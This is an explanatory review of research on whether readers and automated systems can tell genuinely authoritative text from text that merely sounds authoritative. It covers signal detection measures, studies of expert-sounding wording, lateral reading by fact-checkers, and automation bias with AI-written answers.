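# How well readers and automated systems tell authoritative text from text that only sounds authoritative

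## What counts as telling authoritative text from text that only sounds authoritative?

Authoritative text comes from an identifiable source that is competent on the subject and accountable for what it says. Examples include a drug regulator's dosing notice and a statistical office's table of consumer prices. Most readers cannot check such documents themselves, but they rely on them because the source has the relevant knowledge and will have to answer for mistakes.

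Institutional-sounding text has the wording, format or references typical of an official or expert body, whether or not such a body backs it. Regulators write this way, and so can anyone who imitates them. People have long had to deal with imitations, but software now does part of the reading. Search engines rank documents, chatbots summarise them, and other programs grade them or learn from them. Whether people and software can tell real institutional text from imitations is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "tell" means.

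### Sounding official, being checked and being true

The Social Science Research Council essay *Authentic Language in Fake News* presents a fake news story whose wording does not reveal that it is false. In the story, a great white shark bites off the arm of an environmental activist who is trying to hug it during the filming of a Greenpeace promotional video. The story opens as news reports do, with a name, an age and a home town. The fact-checking site Snopes exposed it with outside information: the site the article came from, and a photograph that belonged to a report about a man who had lost his arm to an alligator.

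A real institution can also publish fabricated text. Jayson Blair made up parts of his reporting for *The New York Times*, even though readers could identify the newspaper and hold it to account, and it had editors and a corrections page. Grieve and Woodfield (2023) based their book *The Language of Fake News* on his case because it let them compare real and fake articles by the same reporter.

Checking claims does not guarantee that they are true either. Medical reference works once gave stress and excess acid as the main causes of stomach ulcers, and their editors had checked this against the literature of the day, but the usual cause turned out to be a bacterium. *Veracity and register in fake news analysis* similarly treats fact-checkers' verdicts as a record of how a story compares with the mainstream consensus at the time. Unverified text, whose claims nobody has checked against evidence,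 may well be true. A driver would be foolish to ignore a handwritten sign saying a bridge is closed, even though it has no letterhead or references.

Researchers who test readers have to choose what counts as a right answer. An experiment on spotting false headlines measures something different from one on spotting a fake health agency, even if the press describes both as studies of whether people can recognise misinformation.

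### Surface cues, provenance and content

Suppose a parent finds a leaflet online that gives the safe dose of a painkiller for children. Its surface cues are what the parent can see on the page, such as the medical vocabulary, the logo and the list of references. Its provenance is where it came from, including who wrote it and who handled it afterwards. Its content is the dose, which a pharmacist could compare with trial results.

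Readers can check surface cues at a glance. Checking provenance takes a few minutes and often requires lateral reading, which means leaving the page to find out from other sources who is behind it. Judging the content takes expertise that the parent probably lacks, which is why they wanted a leaflet. A logo is only a surface cue until someone confirms with the agency that the leaflet is genuine, though it is easily mistaken for evidence of provenance.

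Surface cues carry some information, at least when humans write the text. *Truth of Varying Shades*, by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, compared real news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda and concluded that style can help determine truthfulness. The SSRC essay reports that fake articles tend to be shorter than factual ones and to use more adverbs and negative words. These differences help weed out crude fakes, but they don't help with the shark example.

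Style is an even weaker guide to truth when a machine wrote the text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had an early text generator answer questions about news articles, labelled each answer true or false, and trained a classifier (software that sorts texts into classes) to separate them by style. It reached 71% accuracy, against 51% for always guessing the more common class, and only 62% on short answers. Accuracy rose to 83% when the task was to separate the machine's answers from human ones, and in another test the classifier picked out articles containing a single machine-written sentence with 95% accuracy. Style was therefore a far better guide to a sentence's origin than to its truth. One volunteer who judged the answers unaided did about as well as the classifier, while another, who could consult outside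 sources, did clearly better. Two volunteers prove little, and the generators are now old. The underlying argument, that people's style tends to shift when they lie whereas a text generator writes true and false sentences in the same way, has held up better.

### What fluent AI writing does to surface cues

Writing polished official prose used to take effort and expertise. Someone who could write a passable clinical guideline had usually read a few, and had often spent years around the people who write them. The prose didn't prove the claims, but it did suggest that the writer knew the field. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret text, can write the same prose in seconds for someone who knows nothing about medicine. Polished prose is therefore no longer a good way to tell whether a writer knows the field.

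Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared the complexity of the writing in preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review) with whether a journal or conference later published them. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without statistical traces of AI help, but with a worse chance among papers that had them. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The study does not establish cause, and perhaps weaker authors used the tools more often. It also detected AI use from abstracts alone, will have missed authors who edited heavily, and took publication as a stand-in for merit. Whatever the cause, an editor who treats sophisticated prose as a sign of quality will now be misled about some submissions.

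Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelancing website that gave some of its workers a tool for drafting cover letters in April 2023. Before the launch, a letter that closely matched the job advertisement predicted a callback. After the launch, that correlation fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, and employers couldn't see which letters had used it. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not account for the whole drop. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past work, rose by 22%. Employers had shifted from a surface cue towards provenance, which disadvantages newcomers with no work history on the site.

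AI-sounding prose is not a reliable sign that a text only sounds authoritative, because real institutions also use AI to write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that by late 2024 language models had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in those of the United Nations. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) found in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* signs of AI-assisted writing in four of ten American and Chinese government-related document series, among them the publications of China's internet regulator.

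In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected ones, which include those of the European Union and the Internet Archive. AI text is therefore somewhat more common on pages with less of an institution behind them. But a test of authority that rejected every page with AI text would reject many genuine documents and accept every forgery written by a person.

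### What "reliably" means

A reader who believes everything will score perfectly if tested only on genuine documents, and a reader who believes nothing will score perfectly if tested only on forgeries, but neither can tell the two apart. Any measure of skill therefore has to separate the ability to tell documents apart from a general readiness to believe.

Signal detection theory does this. Psychologists first applied it to perception, in tasks such as listening for a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later uses that include lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions. Let H be the share of genuine texts that a reader accepts and F the share of unfounded texts that the same reader accepts. The theory assumes that each text leaves an impression of credibility, which varies from text to text along a bell curve, and that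 the reader accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Genuine texts make a better impression on average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), the measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.8) about 0.84. The formula follows in two steps. Put the average impression of unfounded texts at 0 and the threshold at t. The share of unfounded texts above t is F, so z(F) = −t. Genuine texts average d′, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtract one from the other and t drops out, which is the point of the exercise: d′ does not depend on how trusting the reader is. The acceptance threshold has its own measure, the distance of t from the midpoint between the two averages:

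c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A negative c means that the reader leans towards accepting, a positive c towards rejecting.

A reader who accepts 80% of genuine texts and 60% of unfounded ones has a d′ of 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59. This reader has some skill but not much, and would pick the genuine text about two times in three when shown one of each side by side. Suppose a website then puts a warning about misinformation at the top of every page, and the two rates drop to 60% and 37%.

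| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts accepted (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Unfounded texts accepted (F) | 60% | 37% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.55 | 0.04 |
| Unfounded share of accepted texts, if a tenth of all texts are unfounded | 8% | 6% |
| Unfounded share of accepted texts, if half of all texts are unfounded | 43% | 38% |

The reader now believes far fewer unfounded texts but is no better at telling them from genuine ones. The warning only made the reader stricter, so the reader now disbelieves 40% of genuine texts, up from 20%. A simpler measure, the gap between H and F, grows from 20 to 23 percentage points. This looks like a small gain in skill, but Stanislaw and Todorov count that gap among the measures that mix discrimination with bias. In their similar example from the courtroom, the way a judge defines reasonable doubt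 changes how willing jurors are to convict, without changing how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

The last two rows of the table concern the base rate, the share of unfounded texts among everything the reader meets. If 100 of 1,000 texts are unfounded, the first reader accepts 720 genuine texts and 60 unfounded ones, so 8% of what this reader believes is unfounded. If 500 of the 1,000 are unfounded, the same reader accepts 400 genuine texts and 300 unfounded ones, and the share rises to 43%. To cut that share to 5% without rejecting more genuine texts, the reader would have to accept only about 4% of the unfounded ones, which takes a d′ of about 2.6. Skill that is good enough in a library can therefore be far too low for a subject where half the search results are unfounded.

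An experiment that shows people only false texts therefore measures acceptance but not discrimination. In the example, researchers would see acceptance fall from 60% to 37% and conclude that the warning worked. Something similar happened with the *Bad News* game, which teaches players the tricks of disinformation by showing them weakened examples. The original test used 18 false posts and only 3 true ones, and belief in the false posts fell. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the test in four student-run experiments with 353 participants, 24 false posts and 8 true ones. Belief in false posts fell again, by 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in true posts also fell, by 0.51. One of the four teams found a slightly larger drop for false posts. Across all four, discrimination did not improve, and the evidence favoured "no effect" by about eight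 to one.

The formulas assume bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. Unlike plain accept-or-reject answers, ratings on a scale can test that assumption. They also yield a measure of discrimination that covers every possible threshold, which is why Graham and colleagues used them.

### How automated systems read text

The same two measures apply to software, though software receives text in several ways. A language model receives its input as one sequence of word fragments and computes which fragment is likely to come next. This basic mechanism does not distinguish a letterhead from the sentence beneath it. Developers can attach a web address or a date to a document and train the model to give such labels weight, but the model normally receives the labels as text too.

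Search engines can also use evidence from outside the page, such as links. PageRank, as Visokay and colleagues explain, scores a site by how many others link to it and how important those others are, so it resembles a crude check on reputation. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds documents, the system pastes passages from them into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from those passages. An official-looking falsehood reaches the answer only if the search finds it and the model then uses it. For these systems, H is the share of genuine documents whose claims end up in the answer, and F is the same share for unfounded documents.

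Models also absorb text during training. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, adjusts the numbers inside the model. This changes how likely the model is to produce certain statements, usually without leaving any record of which document they came from. To test whether a model tells good sources from bad ones during training, a researcher would train it on claims from both and count how many of each it later repeats.

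A model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, often those of another model. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and they sometimes feed the scores back into training. For a model judge, H is the share of sound answers it passes and F is the share of unsound answers it passes. A confident tone or an invented reference can raise both. Most of these arrangements end with a person who has their own threshold for accepting an answer. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output without adequate checking, can make that threshold very low.

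## Can readers tell from wording and appearance, and do they check the source?

Readers can judge a claim written in expert language from the text alone, or they can check who is making it. Psychologists have mostly studied the first. They usually add expert-sounding material that is irrelevant to the argument, then test whether readers rate the text more highly.

### Expert language with nothing behind it

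For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Each explanation also came in a version with an added remark about the brain that explained nothing, for instance that scans had linked the effect to the frontal lobe.

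Eighty-one people without training in neuroscience, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts rated explanations on a scale from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But the untrained people and the students rated bad explanations higher when the text mentioned the brain. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower for including irrelevant mentions of the brain.

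Researchers have disagreed about whether this result holds up. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate it had largely failed, while Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, describe it as replicated. They disagree partly because Scurich and Shniderman discussed the effect of irrelevant neuroscience together with the effect of brain pictures, and the findings on pictures have held up poorly. The American radio station KNKX (2013) reported that brain pictures persuade people less than researchers once thought, and perhaps only when the pictures are prominent and readers have little other information.

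The evidence that wording sways readers is stronger. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience wording had a mild but statistically clear effect among laypeople. Other studies have ruled out the simplest alternative, that readers just like longer explanations.

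Väth and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one, conducted in class between 2008 and 2022, 887 German biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation. The brain scans lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to +2. (The paper also prints a conflicting set of classroom averages, but the good explanation without brain scans rated highest in both sets.) In the other experiment, run online with 430 people and all 18 findings, the added neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise.

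Unlike the 2008 study, the online experiment by Väth and colleagues found no clear evidence that the added neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. If it helped both equally, it made lay readers more generous without making them worse at telling the two apart, which in signal detection is a change in threshold. However, recruitment stopped at 584 of the planned 1,000 people, and only 430 of those rated anything, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Readers were also not very good at telling the two apart to begin with. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a seven-point scale, and even some experts with years in academia gave a mere restatement two or three points out of three.

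*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested how irrelevant mathematics affects readers' judgments of research. Eriksson asked 200 Americans who said they had a postgraduate degree to judge the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. He picked one of the two at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract had anything to do with sequential effects.

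The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The average hides large differences between fields:

| Field of degree | Participants | Gain from the equation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

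Eriksson's summary lists medicine among the fields that resisted the equation's effect, but 16 people are too few to support that conclusion. The equation had at least as much effect on people who had read more than 100 research reports as on those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that readers were impressed by mathematics they could not evaluate. He did not test this, and people with science degrees may differ from the others in ways unrelated to their knowledge of mathematics.

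Both of Eriksson's abstracts described real research. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) instead gave 10,195 people in 24 countries two meaningless statements, one attributed to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru. Participants rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible on a seven-point scale, and it was rated higher in every country. The difference was smaller among religious people, by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity, so someone one standard deviation above average would still favour the scientist by about half a point. The result hardly changed when the researchers excluded people who misremembered which source had said what.

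The gap amounts to about 12% of the range of the scale, against about 5% for Eriksson's equation. The comparison is rough, because part of the gap may come from the guru's name lowering ratings. Still, it would make sense for a name to affect ratings more than an equation does, since people cannot check most science for themselves, and Hoogeveen and colleagues regard deference to credible authorities as a useful way to learn. But the participants could not check the attribution either, so for them "a scientist" was one more surface cue. They also saw no meaningful statements, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether they would have preferred these to nonsense when both were attributed to a scientist.

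### News written by machines

Studies of AI-written news tend to test whether readers can tell that a machine wrote it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, describes such a test with news articles of about 200 words. People's accuracy fell as the models grew, and it was close to chance for GPT-3.

Recognizing machine-written text is different from recognizing false claims, because software can write an accurate weather forecast and a person can invent a shark attack. A reader who cannot tell who or what wrote an article may still know that its claims are false. Suppose that machines wrote 500 of 1,000 articles, and that 150 of those are false, compared with 50 of the 500 that people wrote. A reader who identified and rejected every machine-written article would reject 150 of the 200 false articles, but also 350 of the 800 true ones.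 If the false share were the same in both groups, identifying machine text would not help the reader pick out false articles at all.

In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments of short news texts, using one slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and another from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Scores for human and machine texts did not differ significantly on the first slider and overlapped almost completely on the second. None of the six language models, including three small ones that anyone can download, produced text that stood out as recognisably artificial.

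This evidence is weaker than it looks. Machines wrote about 98% of the texts, so if the judgments were split the same way, only about 46 were of human writing. A comparison that small would miss a real difference of a third of a standard deviation about 40% of the time. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. According to the paper, all 1,054 people judged at least five texts each, which would make more than 5,000 judgments. The models are also dated, though newer ones are unlikely to be easier to spot.

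The study used both real and fake stories, but Loth and colleagues do not report whether readers rated the real ones as more legitimate. They report that people who called themselves familiar with fake news judged authenticity somewhat more accurately (a correlation of 0.29). They also describe two groups of participants, "Skeptics" who distrusted nearly everything and "Believers" who trusted nearly everything, and a drift towards calling texts fake after about 30 of them. The two groups and the drift reflect how readily people called a text fake, so they leave open how well people told real stories from fake ones.

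*Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, Jære's press article on the work of the linguist Silje Susanne Alvestad and her colleagues, describes a University of Oslo test in which Americans rated disinformation without knowing who had written it. They found the AI-written texts more credible and informative than the human ones, and more of them wanted to keep reading the AI texts. The AI texts did not score highly on emotional appeal, which surprised Alvestad. Jære gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference. Since all the texts were disinformation, the result could also mean that AI prose sounds more credible whatever it is about.

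Alvestad's group also noticed that AI-written propaganda often cites unnamed authorities, with phrases such as "according to researchers" or "experts believe". It is unknown whether these phrases raised the ratings, but a sceptical reader has no named source to check.

### What people did on screen

In all these experiments, people had to judge a text from what was in front of them, but outside the laboratory they can open another tab. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) tested whether people do this. They asked 45 participants to think aloud while judging live websites on a laptop, and recorded the screen. The participants were ten historians with doctorates and university or college posts, ten professional fact-checkers, and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford University. The researchers repeatedly told them that they could leave the page and search as they normally would.

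In one task, participants viewed pages about bullying from two American medical bodies with similar names. They had up to five minutes for each site and then had to say which was more reliable. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500 members and takes socially conservative positions on sexuality and the family. The College's page had an abstract, references and a doctor as its author, and it advised schools against singling out any group of pupils for protection. The Academy's page reported on a symposium about stigma, including stigma against gay children.

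All ten fact-checkers chose the Academy, and they left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. One of them reached his verdict in less than two minutes. He stayed on the page for eight seconds, then searched for the organisation's name on Google and read about the split in its Wikipedia entry. When he went back to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, he took the phrase "no group should be singled out" as a coded reference to gay pupils and pupils of colour, which he said he would never have known from the article alone.

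The historians spent longer on the page and examined it more closely, but this helped them little. Seven of the ten remarked on its ten references, which included an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group, the Alliance Defense Fund. One historian never left the page and trusted it because a doctor had written it, it cited expert opinion and, she assumed, other members of the College had reviewed it. Five historians would not choose between the two sites. Two others looked into the organisation behind the page almost at once, as the fact-checkers did, and saw its agenda.

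Sixty percent of the students chose the College and 20% chose the Academy. Nine of the 25 never left the College's page, and most of those who did followed links that interested them without looking up who ran the site. Students praised the site's logo, typeface, bullet points and lack of advertisements. One took the ".org" in the address as a hint of government funding. After ten minutes, only three could tell the two organizations' positions apart, and only one had used the fact-checkers' method, after first reading the article for nearly four minutes.

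### The College's objection

The American College of Pediatricians soon published a reply, *Commentary on a Stanford University Study*. Its main author, Den Trumbull, who had also written the bullying page, argues that the researchers were biased against the College from the start and treated participants who disagreed with them as naive. He calls the fact-checkers "opinion checkers" because, he says, they skipped the text and took their view of its publisher from Wikipedia and two hostile advocacy groups, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the American Civil Liberties Union. In his view, the historians and students did the honest work of reading the statement and its references.

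Trumbull has a point about the scoring. Participants got two points for a specific and correct description of a site, one for a vague description and none for a wrong conclusion, and Wineburg and McGrew counted it as wrong to call the two bodies equally trustworthy. Their two coders agreed on 92% of the scores across the main tasks, but this shows only that they applied the rule consistently. The study also did not test whether the College's advice on bullying works, and a small breakaway group can be right about something. Trumbull cites a review of anti-bullying programmes in support of the advice. Wineburg and McGrew answer with figures on how often gay pupils suffer harassment, which do not address whether the advice works. Some students preferred the College's page because it told them more about bullying, which is a sensible reason to find it useful but not to find it reliable.

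His account of what the readers did is less convincing, because their comments show little scrutiny of the evidence. The historians' comments that Wineburg and McGrew reprint are about the names of the journals in the reference list, and none mentions what a cited article found. The students' comments are mostly about layout and tone.

Readers could work out what the College stood for without hostile sources. One of the two quick historians followed the College's own list of resources to the evangelical organisation Focus on the Family. The other saw a headline on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that presented the College as mourning the ruling on same-sex marriage. The College's mission statement says that a married father and mother are the best setting for a child. Its outlook is therefore documented, but concluding from it that the College is less reliable on bullying is a judgement.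 That judgement seems reasonable for a reader with five minutes and no expertise, but Trumbull disputes it, and the task cannot settle the dispute.

Two of the other tasks are more useful here because their answers do not depend on anyone's opinion of the College. In one, participants judged the site minimumwage.com, which describes its sponsor, the Employment Policies Institute, as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind both the site and the institute. In the other, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against job protection for teachers in California. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

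| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying: score for the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Bullying: score for the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage: score before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Minimum wage: traced the site to the PR firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Lawsuit: average time to find the backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
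| Lawsuit: score (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

On the minimum wage task, the fact-checkers did much better than the other participants. Sharing the researchers' opinions can't explain this, because participants either found the firm behind the institute or did not. One fact-checker left the article after six seconds, found the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful" and searched for its name. Within about two minutes she had reached a radio story in which a *New York Times* reporter described visiting the institute and finding no sign that it had an office. But leaving the page only helps people who know how to search. A historian also tried to look the site up, but her searches returned pages of results from the institute itself, and she went back to reading its research.

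The lawsuit task supports the researchers less clearly. The students found Welch's name fastest. The fact-checkers led only in the score, which gave top marks for finding the name in an established source and confirming it elsewhere. One student found the right answer in 34 seconds on a teachers' union site but could expect only one point under these rules, so points depended on care as well as correctness. The scoring does count against Trumbull's charge of political bias, since it treated a union's website as a questionable source.

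### What 45 people can show

In Spector's *Fact checkers outperform historians when evaluating online information* (2017), Wineburg calls his group "the opposite of a random sample". He and McGrew had looked for people they expected to do well. Historians evaluate sources for a living, and Stanford rejects about 95% of its applicants. If people like these take a logo and a reference list for evidence, then intelligence and training with documents are not enough, and a group chosen this way shows that better than a random sample would.

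The samples are too small to give precise percentages. Even if the 25 students had been drawn at random from Stanford's first-year students, the 60% who chose the College would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 39% and 79%. The fact-checkers' ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. Neither figure can be generalized to the public.

The study also can't show that the fact-checkers succeeded because they left the page. They were younger than the historians, worked online all day and knew the political leanings of many websites. Some may have come across the College before. The two historians who behaved like fact-checkers did well, which suggests that the habit matters, but there were only two of them. A proper test would teach lateral reading to some people and not to others, as several courses have since done. The setting probably also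 made everyone more likely to check sources than they would be at home, because they knew a researcher was watching and had just been told they could open new tabs.

Larger assessments suggest that ordinary students check less. Bomey (2020), in *College students struggle to spot misinformation online as 2020 election approaches*, reported on a study by the same Stanford research group with 263 students at a large state university on the American East Coast. Although the students could use the internet freely, two-thirds failed to notice that a news story came from a satirical website, and more than nine in ten did not discover that a public relations firm had set up a supposedly unbiased site about the minimum wage. Many visited no other website. At Stanford, 40% had traced such a site to its firm, although the researchers had prompted most of them to look for who was behind it.

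An earlier assessment by the group covered 7,804 students from middle school to college, and Spector reports that false or misleading material easily fooled them. These numbers are large enough to rule out the possibility that the Stanford undergraduates were just a few unusual cases. However, both pages in the 263-student study were unreliable, so the results show that students accept such pages too readily, but not how much more readily they accept reliable ones.

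## How far do people rely on AI-written answers, and do citations make them more careful?

Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has even fewer clues to reliability than the Stanford students had with the two pages on bullying. The answer may be only a few fluent paragraphs, with no logo, author or "About" page, and it would look much the same if it were wrong. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how far people rely on machines, but mostly machines that raised an alarm or recommended an action.

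### From cockpit alarms to written advice

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a fault because no alarm went off, and errors of commission, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because the system wrongly reports a fire. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, researchers have observed both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and automation bias among doctors who use AI for diagnosis.

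In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their own estimate across an important threshold (25%) to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560). That figure understates how often wrong advice changes a correct judgement, because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert had already made the mistake alone. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the experts' estimates worse.

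Experts may resist automation bias better than most people. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) discusses ten studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of those ten studies hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge things they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others gave experts tasks like those in their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts and suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants in this research had no reason to check the system's output.

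Unlike an alarm, a written answer usually comes with reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that some researchers expected such reasons to help people spot wrong answers. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI system. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, but also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

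People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed with such answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. One of the contradictory answers said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make the share about half.

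AI-written text can also influence people who never asked for advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people used a chatbot as a writing aid. The chatbot's suggestions shifted the opinions expressed in their texts, and their own opinions shifted in the same direction.

### Doctors with training in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, who had better reason than most people to be careful. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

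In this randomised trial, which ran from June to August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references, or ignore the AI. Half of them saw the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them, while the other half saw a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

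Three physicians scored each participant's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the participant was in. Participants given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. For those given advice with planted errors, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%.

The two average scores differ by 11.6 points, but the published difference is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The published figure comes from a statistical model that estimates how far apart the groups would be if they were alike in other respects. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group could easily have better diagnosticians by chance. If the group that saw the errors was slightly stronger to begin with, the plain averages understate the harm and the adjustment widens the gap. The same adjustment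 raised the difference in first-choice diagnoses from 14.4 points to 18.3.

These figures are averages over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

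Automation bias accounts for only part of this gap. On the faulty cases, one group had bad advice and the other had good advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. A physician who ignored ChatGPT might have scored somewhere in between. The study would have needed a third group without AI to separate the two effects, and an untrained group to measure how much the course helped.

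The trial is still evidence that AI advice can mislead experts even in their own field. The participants were doctors making diagnoses, and a course on AI did not stop them from making serious mistakes. However, no real patient depended on the result, and the advice was wrong far more often than the doctors may have expected. A later trial tested whether warning cues would help physicians more than the course did.

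### Patients and medical answers

Patients are less able than doctors to notice bad medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They ran three experiments with 300 people in total, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors.

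In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for the doctors' answers, 53% for the accurate AI answers and 50% for the inaccurate ones, which is about the same as chance. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong.

That result concerns authorship, and, as with AI-written news, readers can learn little about whether a text is true from who wrote it. The second experiment is more useful because participants rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Accurate AI answers scored highest on validity, trustworthiness and completeness, so accuracy apparently made some difference. But participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow them, even where the advice was potentially harmful. In the third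 experiment, people trusted the accurate AI answers more when the researchers presented them as a doctor's.

The "low accuracy" class included answers that one physician rated "yes" and the other three rated "maybe", so some of these answers may have been more vague or incomplete than false. The doctors' answers were hasty, and some contained spelling mistakes. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The AI answered that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

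The doctor's reply is far more useful, but a patient who doesn't know the subject could easily mistake the AI's caution for expertise. Participants in the first experiment found the AI answers slightly easier to understand, rating them about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the doctors' answers. Clear writing helps in medical advice, but the inaccurate answers were as clear as the accurate ones.

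### When checking takes effort

People who could find a mistake may still not look for it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the figures, so they knew which ones were wrong. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors.

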